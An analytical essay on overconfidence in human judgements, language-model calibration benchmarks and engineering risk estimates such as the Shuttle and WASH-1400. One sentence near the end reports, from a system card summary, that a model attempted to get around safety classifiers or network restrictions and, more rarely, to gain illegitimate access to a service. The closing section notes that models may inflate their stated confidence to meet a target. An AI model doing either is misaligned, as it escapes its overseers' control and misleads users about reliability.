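In one experiment that Plous describes in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, volunteers answered hundreds of general knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. They gave each answer a probability of being right, from 0.5 to 1. Answers they gave a probability of 1 were right only 70% to 85% of the time.

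The second experiment used odds instead of probabilities, because the volunteers might have misunderstood probabilities and because odds have no upper limit. Volunteers saw more than a hundred pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning. They chose the cause they thought kills more people in the United States and stated the odds that they were right. The table includes two later versions of the experiment.

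| Stated odds | Implied error rate | Actual error rate | Actual errors divided by implied errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 25% | About 25% | About 1 |
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 27% | 27 |
| 10,000 to 1 up to 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.01% to 0.0001% | 10% to 15% | At least 1,000 |
| 50 to 1 or longer, after a lecture on odds | 2% or less | About 20% | At least 10 |
| 1,000 to 1, after a lecture on odds | 0.1% | About 17% | About 170 |
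| 50 to 1 or longer, with money at stake | 2% or less | 12% | At least 6 |

The volunteers' accuracy still rose with their stated odds, from 73% at 100 to 1 to between 85% and 90% at 10,000 to 1 or longer. In log odds, accuracy rose by about 0.7 to 1.2, while the stated odds rose by at least 4.6.

Volunteers were overconfident even after instruction. Before one version of the experiment, they heard a 20-minute lecture on odds and probability and received a chart for converting between them. They still gave odds of 1,000 to 1 when 5 to 1 would have been accurate.

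People were still overconfident when asked to bet money on their answers. The researchers asked 42 volunteers whether they would bet on the answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or longer, and 39 said yes, although the bets would have cost them more than $140 in total. In another version, 13 of 19 volunteers agreed to play for real money, and each would have lost between $1 and $11 if the experimenters hadn't waived the losses. Their error rate was 12%, compared with 20% after the lecture, but the two groups aren't comparable because six people had declined to play. The volunteers' willingness to bet makes it hard to argue that they were only using long odds as a figure of speech.

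Early critics of this research blamed the overconfidence it found on obscure questions. Later studies found overconfidence of 10 to 15 percentage points, averaged over all confidence levels, when people predicted their own and others' everyday behaviour. Plous also lists groups with little or no overconfidence, including expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US weather forecasters, all of whom regularly learn how their judgements turned out. Nobody gets such feedback on one-in-a-million claims, because a lifetime of them would produce hardly any errors.

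### Intervals that should almost always contain the answer

Researchers can also ask for a range that is nearly certain to contain an unknown quantity. Plous cites a 1982 review of studies in which people gave 98% intervals. Across nearly 15,000 judgements, the intervals contained the right answer 68% of the time, so people missed 16 times as often as they should have.

Language models do about as badly. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested them on rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The recorded answer to each question is a power of ten. The researchers asked for intervals at four confidence levels (90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%) on 500 test questions. On average, the 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time, so they missed 35 times as often as they should have. Some of the recorded answers, which come from a collection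 of student competition questions, may be wrong, but such errors are unlikely to explain so many misses.

Across the models, coverage stayed roughly flat as the requested confidence level rose. GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. If coverage was still about 65% at the 99.8% level, the models missed about 175 times as often as they should have. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it had access to only part of its own range of possible answers, and gives an interval that covers nearly all of that part and nothing beyond it.

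They corrected the intervals with conformal prediction. On separate questions with known answers, the tester measures how far each answer falls outside the model's interval, then widens every new interval by a distance that would have been enough to cover the required share of those answers. This brought coverage close to the requested levels, but the correction needs more data as the level rises. With n calibration questions and a target level c, the method ranks the distances from smallest to largest and uses the one at position c × (n + 1), rounded up. The benchmark has 500 training questions. If all of them are used for calibration, the 99% correction depends on the fifth-largest distance and the 99.8% correction on the largest alone. A 99.9% correction needs at least 999 questions.

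Other results show underconfidence. Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval, in which a model gets a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability, so the tester doesn't have to wait for errors. The models were overconfident about the one-year range, where their confidence averaged 34.2% and the true probability 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their confidence averaged 80.5% and the true probability 92.0%, so they put the chance of a miss at more than twice its true value.

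People show the same pattern, known as the hard–easy effect. Michael and colleagues explain it by treating confidence as a noisy signal that changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. The same test can then show underconfidence on easy questions and overconfidence among the most confident answers, because some answers reach the top of the scale through noise alone. Whether answers given at 99.9% confidence are overconfident or underconfident may therefore depend on the mix of questions, and a result from a hard benchmark may not apply to routine work.

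### Two KalshiBench tables that disagree

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built KalshiBench from questions on Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. Five models forecast 300 questions that resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' stated training cut-offs. The paper gives conflicting figures for GPT-5.2's accuracy at high confidence. Its main finding on high confidence is that GPT-5.2 was right on only 33.7% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, which Nel calls worse than chance. But another table puts its error rate above 90% confidence at 27.7%, which would make it right 72.3% of the time.

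| Model | Answers in the 90–100% bin | Average confidence in the bin | "Accuracy" in the bin | Error rate above 90% in the other table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 94.6% | 70.0% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39 | 93.7% | 30.8% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 104 | 95.9% | 33.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 94.1% | 46.2% | 32.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 61 | 94.8% | 37.7% | 31.1% |

The wording of the prompt probably explains the conflict. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" and then give its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". A model that answers "no" with 96% confidence should therefore write 4. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once. It is much more likely that GPT-5.2 was giving its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen than that it contradicted itself in at least 230 of its 300 responses.

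The "accuracy" column appears to show how often the events happened, regardless of what the model predicted. For GPT-5.2, multiplying each bin's figure by its number of answers gives 0, 18, 24, 20, 24 and 35, a total of 121. That is the number of questions that resolved as "yes", whereas GPT-5.2 got 196 answers right. The other models' totals also match their "yes" counts, except that Qwen3's is one short and three of its answers are missing from the bins.

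On this reading, 35 of the 104 events in GPT-5.2's top bin happened, and GPT-5.2 was right about most of the 104 because it had usually answered "no". Both published figures can then be correct, but only the 27.7% is an error rate. This is an inference from the tables, and only the individual responses could confirm it. The table of error rates gives no counts and may leave out answers at exactly 90%, so the two tables may not cover the same answers.

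If this reading is right, GPT-5.2 was still badly overconfident. Its average confidence in the top bin implies an error rate of about 4%, but it was wrong nearly seven times as often. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy would be about 24 percentage points, not the 62 that Nel reports, and the gap for DeepSeek-V3.2 would be about 8 points instead of 63. The lower figures fit Nel's own advice to users to expect error rates of 20% to 30% when a model is at least 90% confident.

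The misreading would also affect the overall scores. Nel reports an ECE of 0.395 for GPT-5.2 and 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5, and concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. The gap between GPT-5.2's average confidence (80.1%) and its accuracy (65.3%) means its corrected ECE would be at least 0.148, though the exact value can't be calculated from the published tables. Its Brier score of 0.433 has the same fault, because treating the stated numbers as probabilities of "yes" reproduces that score from the bins to within 0.003. This also makes doubtful the finding that four of the five models did worse than a constant forecast of the base rate.

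Claude Opus 4.5 seems mostly to have followed the prompt, since it answered "no" 191 times and gave a number below 50 on 177 questions. Its forecasts below 10% can therefore be combined with those above 90%, for a total of 56 confident forecasts. If the stated probabilities were accurate, three of these would be expected to be wrong. Thirteen were, which is 4.3 times as many (exact 95% interval about 2.3 to 7.4). This is probably the cleanest evidence of overconfidence in the benchmark, though the average confidence of these forecasts was about 95%, well short of extreme.

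Other forecasting results are more favourable to language models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares models with market prices on the Prophet Arena platform. All the selected models had a lower ECE than the market, but the best of them only matched the market's Brier score.

### Two hundred private questions

ConfidenceBench avoids KalshiBench's ambiguity by asking for the probability that the chosen answer is correct. For this benchmark, described by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, the first author wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private, so that no model could have seen them in training. There are 50 questions in each of four categories:

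- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- calculations in which a small rounding error leads to a plausible wrong answer
- exact words from well-known books
- facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day

Fifteen models answered every question three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average, and five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

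The order of the top three is unreliable because the two models led the volunteer by only 0.002, while their scores had standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.012 across the three runs. A tie on the Brier score also doesn't mean equal calibration. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that differences in accuracy confound comparisons based on ECE or the Brier score. Gemini was right on 82.7% of questions and Claude on 76.0%, so Gemini's greater accuracy may have made up for worse calibration. A smoothed version of ECE supports this, as it was worse for Gemini (0.115) than for Claude (0.059).

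Refusals also affected the scores. Some models declined to reproduce words from copyrighted books, and GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time. The researchers replaced these responses with a random answer at 25% confidence. This stops a model from improving its score by refusing hard questions, but part of the score is then based on random answers instead of the model's own.

The benchmark provides very little evidence about calibration at 99% confidence. Answers about the 50 unknowable facts shouldn't be given at that level, which leaves at most 150 questions, and repeating them doesn't produce independent observations. If a model answered all 150 correctly, the upper bound on its error rate would still be 2%. The benchmark could detect gross overconfidence. If a model gave all 150 answers at 99% confidence, a test that flagged five or more errors would detect a true error rate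 of 4.5% about 80% of the time. Few models would give that many answers at 99% confidence, and the published diagram for the best and worst models groups all confidence levels from 90% to 100% in one bin.

The headline score is even less informative about calibration at extreme confidence levels, because the Brier penalty for stating 99.9% instead of 99% is less than a seventieth of Claude's standard deviation between runs.

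### Fast growth that comes to an end

Models that score higher on ordinary forecasting questions don't necessarily forecast the tail better. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grew ever faster and then fell. All three work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench.

The researchers first had computer players compete in Freeciv, a strategy game about building empires, and stopped each game partway through. A language model read a report on the state of the game and forecast quantities such as a nation's treasury, territory and population. It gave five quantiles for each quantity, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, and the researchers scored them with the CRPS. They then ranked up to 30 models by their results on general benchmarks and calculated the correlation between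 this ranking and the ranking by forecast accuracy. A correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable model always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse.

| Series | Rank correlation between capability and accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated world, nearest horizon | +0.67 | Not stated with the result |
| Simulated world, furthest horizon | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
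| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Straight-line growth followed by a crash | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| Measles, two weeks ahead | +0.64 | +0.33 to +0.85 |
| Measles, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 | −0.70 to −0.03 |

Comparing simulated epidemics with a straight-line series helps to explain why more capable models did worse on the epidemics. In the 50 epidemics, infections grew exponentially until a public health measure reduced transmission. The models saw 60 steps of the growth phase as plain numbers and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. The control series grew in a straight line before a similar crash, and the more capable models did better on it, so a crash alone doesn't produce the effect. On the epidemics, the more capable models recognised the exponential trend and extended it further, which led to larger errors when it ended.

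The measles data are the best real-world evidence because the researchers used all 1,339 state-level seasons from 1928 to 1962 with good enough records, rather than choosing seasons in which something unusual had happened. The effect also appeared for Covid-19, US house prices and hyperinflation, but the researchers had picked those cases knowing that the growth had ended. It didn't appear for influenza, whose epidemics grow less explosively.

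Models from different companies differ in more than capability, so Merrill and colleagues also compared two sizes of Llama 3.1, each with and without the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Greater size and assistant training each made the long-range epidemic forecasts worse, and the two effects compounded. Neither made forecasts of straight-line growth worse.

Telling the models what the numbers represented sometimes helped. For measles, one sentence saying the series tracked a communicable disease moved the correlation between capability and performance at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. For Covid-19, naming the country and the start date moved it from −0.49 to +0.39, so the more capable models did better again. For hyperinflation, naming the series made no difference, even though models asked directly about the episodes identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. In one forecast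 for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

Brier scores for single thresholds didn't reveal the problem. On yes-or-no questions about the simulated world, such as whether a treasury would be larger than at an earlier turn, capability correlated with better Brier scores (+0.45). For measles, the correlation was close to zero. To rule out differences between the questions as the explanation, Merrill and colleagues also derived yes-or-no forecasts from the quantiles for the four simulated quantities that often fall. Capability still correlated with better Brier scores (+0.50), but it correlated with worse CRPS for the same forecasts (−0.50).

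For example, suppose measles cases fall from 1,000 to 200 over the forecast period. Two models gave a 70% chance of more than 1,000 cases at the end, so their Brier scores at that threshold are equal. One put its 90th percentile at 5,000 cases and the other at 500,000, so their pinball losses at that quantile are 480 and 49,980.

The tail in this study is the 90th percentile, which outcomes should exceed one time in ten if the forecaster is calibrated, so the results are not direct evidence about events with a chance of 1% or 0.1%. They also reflect the size of the errors more than their frequency. A 90th percentile estimate that is far too high produces a large loss, but outcomes will exceed it less than 10% of the time, so the model overstates the risk of a high outcome. In severe measles seasons, the stronger models' high estimates were closer to the actual peaks, but these models scored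 worse in ordinary seasons, which were more numerous.

### How far the evidence reaches

No published test appears to show whether a current language model's answers at 99.9% confidence are more reliable than its answers at 99%. The test by Epstein and colleagues comes closest, with its 99% and 99.8% intervals, but it used small, old models. For leading models, the evidence at the top of the scale uses whole-number percentages. It includes Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79% accuracy at 100% confidence and the audit by Sánchez, in which GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Small tests can detect gaps that large, but they usually can't distinguish 99% accuracy from 99.9%.

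Two other forecasting studies used larger sets of questions. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses 965 held-out questions to compare models trained with different scores as rewards. The model trained on the log score had the best log score and the lowest ECE, while the one trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score. This fits the idea that a log reward gives a model a stronger incentive to be calibrated at extreme probabilities, but the calibration diagram can't confirm it because its bins are equally spaced. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. The table shows how many errors a calibrated model would make on each test if it had the same extreme confidence in every answer.

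| Test | Questions | Errors at 99% confidence | Errors at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | 200 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Nel | 300 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Epstein and colleagues | 500 | 5 | 0.5 |
| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* | 965 | 9.7 | 1 |
| *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* | 3,000 | 30 | 3 |

A model would give only some of its answers with such high confidence. If it were 99.9% sure on one question in ten, the Polymarket set would supply the 300 or so answers needed to detect a tenfold understatement of its error rate. The researchers drew the set from more than 600,000 resolved markets, but they mainly analyze aggregate Brier scores, which this understatement would barely change.

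The methods in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* can estimate far smaller probabilities, but only of what a model will write, not of whether what it writes is correct.

Developers' own reports add little. Those that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked had no calibration figures. In the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes results on factual questions in terms of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which doesn't show how often the model is wrong when it states a given probability. The card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July 2026, mentions "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The same summary reports that attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service occurred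 in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Anthropic can therefore count events rarer than one in 10,000 when it can recognise them. Counting wrong answers at that rate would also require an answer key with almost no errors.

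## Engineering risk estimates that proved far too low

Engineers often have to estimate probabilities too small to check by counting, and accidents have since shown that some of their estimates were far too low. NASA managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. The Shuttles flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, and two of them ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew.

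### The Shuttle: 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the first loss of a Space Shuttle, the Challenger accident of January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he compared estimates of the chance of disaster from people inside the programme. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, while management gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

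The record of earlier rockets supported the engineers. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs. He thought special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, so even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would have meant a booster failure on 1 flight in 500, which is 200 times management's estimate for all causes together.

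NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew. They wrote in a 1985 safety analysis that because the Shuttle did, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also argued that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities, and cited the past success of those programmes. Feynman objected that they were appealing to history while rejecting Ullian's use of it, and that the engineers' judgement differed enormously from management's.

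| Chance of loss per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00135 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.135 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 50 | 2.7 | 75% |

Two losses in 135 flights give an exact 95% confidence interval of about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19 for the risk of loss per flight. If that risk was constant over the programme, management's figure was too low by a factor of at least 180.

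*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's final risk model and 30 years of flight experience to estimate how dangerous the earlier shuttle flights had been. The risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It then dropped in steps, mostly after the two accidents, and by the end it was lower by almost a factor of ten. The news site collectSPACE reported NASA's risk estimates as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with the Challenger accident. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives 1 in 12 for the first flight, also from NASA's retrospective work.

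These figures come from a model built with hindsight, and they may be somewhat high. The Shuttle completed its first 24 flights without a loss, which had only a 7% chance of happening at the risks collectSPACE reported. But if these figures are even roughly right, management's estimate for the early flights was too low by a factor of nearly 10,000. Benjamin and colleagues show two earlier risk analyses that were much better. One put the chance of a loss at 1 in 35, and the other put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

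### Multiplying the parts of a reactor

Nuclear engineers had even less experience to draw on. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, US officials polled experts in 1957 and put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at around one in a million per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400, replaced such polls with a calculation. About 60 people worked on it for three years under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The types of reactor they examined had run commercially for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record could show only that the chance of a meltdown was below about 1 in 67 per reactor-year.

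The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree works backward from the failure of a safety system to the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. Data on those components give the chance that the system fails, even if the whole system has never failed.

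Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years and emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. If those two failures are enough to melt the core, this path leads to a meltdown once in 100,000 reactor-years. The team added up all the paths it had identified and estimated the risk of a meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. The team acknowledged that nobody could prove the list of paths complete, but thought it unlikely that it had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

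The NRC then asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated". They found faults in both directions:

- The team had too little data for many components, and it dealt poorly with failures that share a cause. Lewis and colleagues also doubted its conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added almost nothing to the risk.
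- On the other side, the calculation gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as they had in a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Many of its inputs were also deliberately pessimistic, out of regulatory habit.

Lewis and colleagues still considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more widely. One committee member doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could establish. The industry's reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the estimate was probably too high and that, if it was too low, it was by a factor of less than four.

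### Which accidents count

The core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, six months after the Lewis report. Several researchers have since compared WASH-1400 with the record, and their results depend on what they count. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 1 per 5,000 reactor-years, which is four times the WASH-1400 estimate. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counts eight commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted. It counts the three damaged reactors at Fukushima separately and adds two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany.

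The NRC report *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) collects other counts, which give rates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year. The table gives the observed-to-expected ratio for five of the possible counts.

| Accidents counted | Number seen | Number expected at 1 in 20,000 | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US water-cooled reactors only | 1 | 0.19 | 5 (0.1–29) |
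| Three best-known accidents, Fukushima once | 3 | 0.75 | 4 (0.8–12) |
| Six reactors, leaving out doubtful cases | 6 | 0.77 | 8 (2.9–17) |
| Raju's eight commercial reactors | 8 | 0.76 | 10 (4.5–21) |
| Eleven reactors, including experimental ones | 11 | 0.72 | 15 (7.6–27) |

If one or three accidents are counted, the interval includes 1 and the record doesn't refute WASH-1400, but if eight are counted, the estimate is too low by a factor of at least 4.5. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies (2014)* reports that no authoritative public record of nuclear accidents exists and that the definition of an accident is unclear, so the count can't be checked against an official list.

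Raju counts Fukushima as three meltdowns because each of its reactors also contributes to the total of reactor-years, which is the right way to estimate an average rate per reactor. But one tsunami caused all three, so they are no more independent than three rewordings of one test question. The intervals in the last three rows treat them as independent and are therefore too narrow.

Siu and colleagues object to pooling the world's reactors. In risk models, the chance of core damage varies between US plants from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and operators have changed their plants since the early accidents. WASH-1400 also covered only the two reactor types then common in the United States, and Chernobyl's reactor was a different type. These are good reasons not to apply a world average to a particular plant. However, the evidence that plants differ so much comes largely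 from the same kind of model that the accident record is supposed to test. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between the models' estimates and the accident record should prompt modellers to re-examine their methods.

Estimates for newer reactors are far lower than the one in WASH-1400. Raju quotes manufacturers' figures of about 1 in 1.4 million per reactor-year for Areva's EPR and 1 in 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000. Given that the industry has had eight accidents, Raju puts the probability that its true rate is as low as the figure quoted for the EPR at 5 × 10⁻²⁴. Counting Fukushima once and allowing safety to improve exponentially with experience raises this probability to 10⁻¹¹.

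This shows that reactors in general have not been that safe, but the manufacturers were describing new designs. Raju's allowance for progress also assumes that the accident rate has fallen by a factor of 50 at most. Under that limit, the rate could match the EPR's figure today only if it had started no higher than 1 in 28,000, which the early accidents make very unlikely. The result therefore depends heavily on the limit. The record can't confirm the manufacturers' figures either, since supporting the EPR's would take more than four million reactor-years without core damage.

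### How far off careful estimates usually are

Benjamin and colleagues looked for a pattern across several technologies by comparing each one's total risk early in its life with the part that came from causes engineers already understood.

| System | Total early risk divided by known risk |
|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | About 10 |
| Atlas rockets | About 3 |
| Delta rockets | About 1 |
| Space Shuttle before the Challenger accident | About 5 |
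| Nuclear reactors when WASH-1400 appeared | 4 to 10 |
| Hydro-mechanical devices | About 6 |
| US Army equipment | About 3 |

Only the Shuttle and reactor figures involve a detailed risk model. For the rockets, Benjamin and colleagues inferred the known risk from how failure rates fell over time, and for the last two rows they assumed that better technology accounted for a factor of two. A careful analysis of the Shuttle before Challenger's last flight would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about five, whereas management's figure was too low by a factor of thousands.

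Delta did best because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in five of its first ten launches, so Delta's designers already knew about most of the problems that would otherwise have surprised them.

Predictions about parts of a system have proved more accurate than predictions about the whole. Siu and colleagues cite a comparison of predicted and observed reliability for five types of reactor safety system. The predictions matched the observations reasonably well for four types, and the fifth had too little operating data to judge. Early analysts used expert judgement to estimate how often accidents begin, and their estimates turned out to be too high.

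Commercial aviation is the best example of a very low risk estimate that has held up in practice. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators started with a goal of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that about 100 different failures could cause a fatal crash in a large aircraft and divided the goal equally among them, which allows each failure once in a billion hours. *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, published in the MIT Press Reader, reports that, judging by the accident record, critical systems do average more than a billion hours between failures.

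Airlines fly enough to check a target of this kind, although it is not a prediction. Ten thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulate a billion hours in about 33 years. The goal of one accident per 10 million hours is much easier to test, because such a fleet flies that many hours every four months. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2016) argues that we can know how reliable airliners are in a way that we can't for reactors, although calculating such low failure rates in advance is just as problematic for both. The aviation record covers only accidents that investigators attribute to technology, so it doesn't measure the total risk of flying.

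### Famous failures are a selected sample

Judging risk estimates by famous disasters is a case of the forecaster's dilemma, because people investigate an estimate only after something goes wrong. Suppose 1,000 projects each have a correctly estimated 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. On average, one of them will have a disaster, and its estimate will look far too low. If the true chance were 1 in 100, making every estimate ten times too low, about ten projects would have disasters, and the estimates for the other 990 would still look right.

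Selection can explain some of these cases but not others. If WASH-1400 was right, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years was about 4%. Among 25 industries with accurate estimates, we would expect one to have a record at least that bad, and it would attract attention. Selection can't explain the Shuttle's two losses, which had a chance of about one in a million under management's figure. We would expect a record like that in only one of about a million such programmes if their estimates were accurate.

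The sample is too small and unusual to show how often very low estimates are wrong, or by how much, but it is better evidence of how they go wrong.

### Five causes, and whether language models share them

These cases apply to language models only by analogy. A risk estimate for a machine describes one system, whereas a language model gives a separate confidence for each answer. Language models are also much easier to test, because they can answer thousands of questions in the time it takes to prepare one launch.

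**Omitted failure modes.** WASH-1400, a 1975 study, estimated how often emergency cooling would fail but left out the possibility that operators would lack the instruments to diagnose a problem, as happened at Three Mile Island. A later NRC study, NUREG-1150, lists pump seal failures and hidden links between systems among the dangers that engineers were less aware of in 1975. It advises caution about any core damage estimate below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

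A language model could make the same mistake if its confidence accounts only for the sources of error it has identified. It might assign 99.9% confidence to a calculation without allowing for the chance that it misread the question or that a fact has changed since its training. A tester can check for this by asking the model to list the ways each answer could be wrong, then finding the cause of each error it makes at extreme confidence. If most of the causes are missing from the lists, the model's confidence probably leaves them out too.

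The Shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so that surprise alone implied a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. A tester can similarly record how often each new batch of questions reveals a new kind of error, and if new kinds keep appearing, the tester's list of known errors is incomplete.

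Raju describes a 1966 assessment in which General Electric multiplied three subsystem failure rates of 1 in 100 per year to get a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The multiplication is valid only if the subsystems fail independently, which they don't when a shared cause disables several of them. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion years.

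Even a small overlap in the causes of failure matters. Two pumps that each fail one time in 100 will both fail one time in 10,000 if their failures are independent. If a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, the pumps will fail together about one time in 1,000.

Confidence based on agreement can have this fault, whether the agreement is between repeated samples, between a model and its own second check, or between models trained on similar text. Counting joint errors on graded questions can reveal it. If three models each miss 100 of 1,000 questions and their errors are independent, all three should miss the same question about once. If all three miss the same 30 questions, they are wrong together 30 times as often as multiplying their error rates would suggest.

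**Officials treated past survival as evidence of safety.** Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the Shuttle's booster joints on several flights before Challenger's last. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. The Shuttle had completed 24 flights without a loss before Challenger's last launch. By the exact method, that record was compatible with a risk as high as 1 in 9 per flight.

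NASA officials also changed their definition of failure to count only a complete fracture of a turbine blade, while US aviation regulators treat a crack as a failure. By NASA's definition, no Shuttle engine had failed.

A language model doesn't usually keep a record of how its past answers turned out, so this fault is more likely in the people who use it. An operator may have received no complaints about answers at 99.9% confidence because users don't notice errors. The operator can define what counts as an error, then grade a random sample of those answers and calculate an upper bound on the error rate.

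Near misses give earlier warning than accidents. An NRC review covering 1969 to 1979 identified 169 accident precursors, 52 of them significant, in 19,400 event reports, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. For a language model, a right answer reached through faulty reasoning could count as a near miss, but the ratio of near misses to errors may not be fixed.

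**Targets and incentives.** Estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail varied with who made them:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman concluded that management exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", whether for its own benefit or for outsiders. Regulators' targets can also create pressure to underestimate risk. Raju reports that Indian guidelines call for new plants with an estimated core damage rate below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which gives a designer a reason to keep revising the assumptions until the estimate meets the target.

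Language models are susceptible to adjusting their confidence to meet a target, because training can reward confident answers and a prompt can suggest the number the user wants. A tester can check for this by asking a model the same questions with and without an instruction that the user will discard any answer below 99.9% confidence. If many more answers reach 99.9% with the instruction but accuracy at that level falls, the model is adjusting its confidence to the target.

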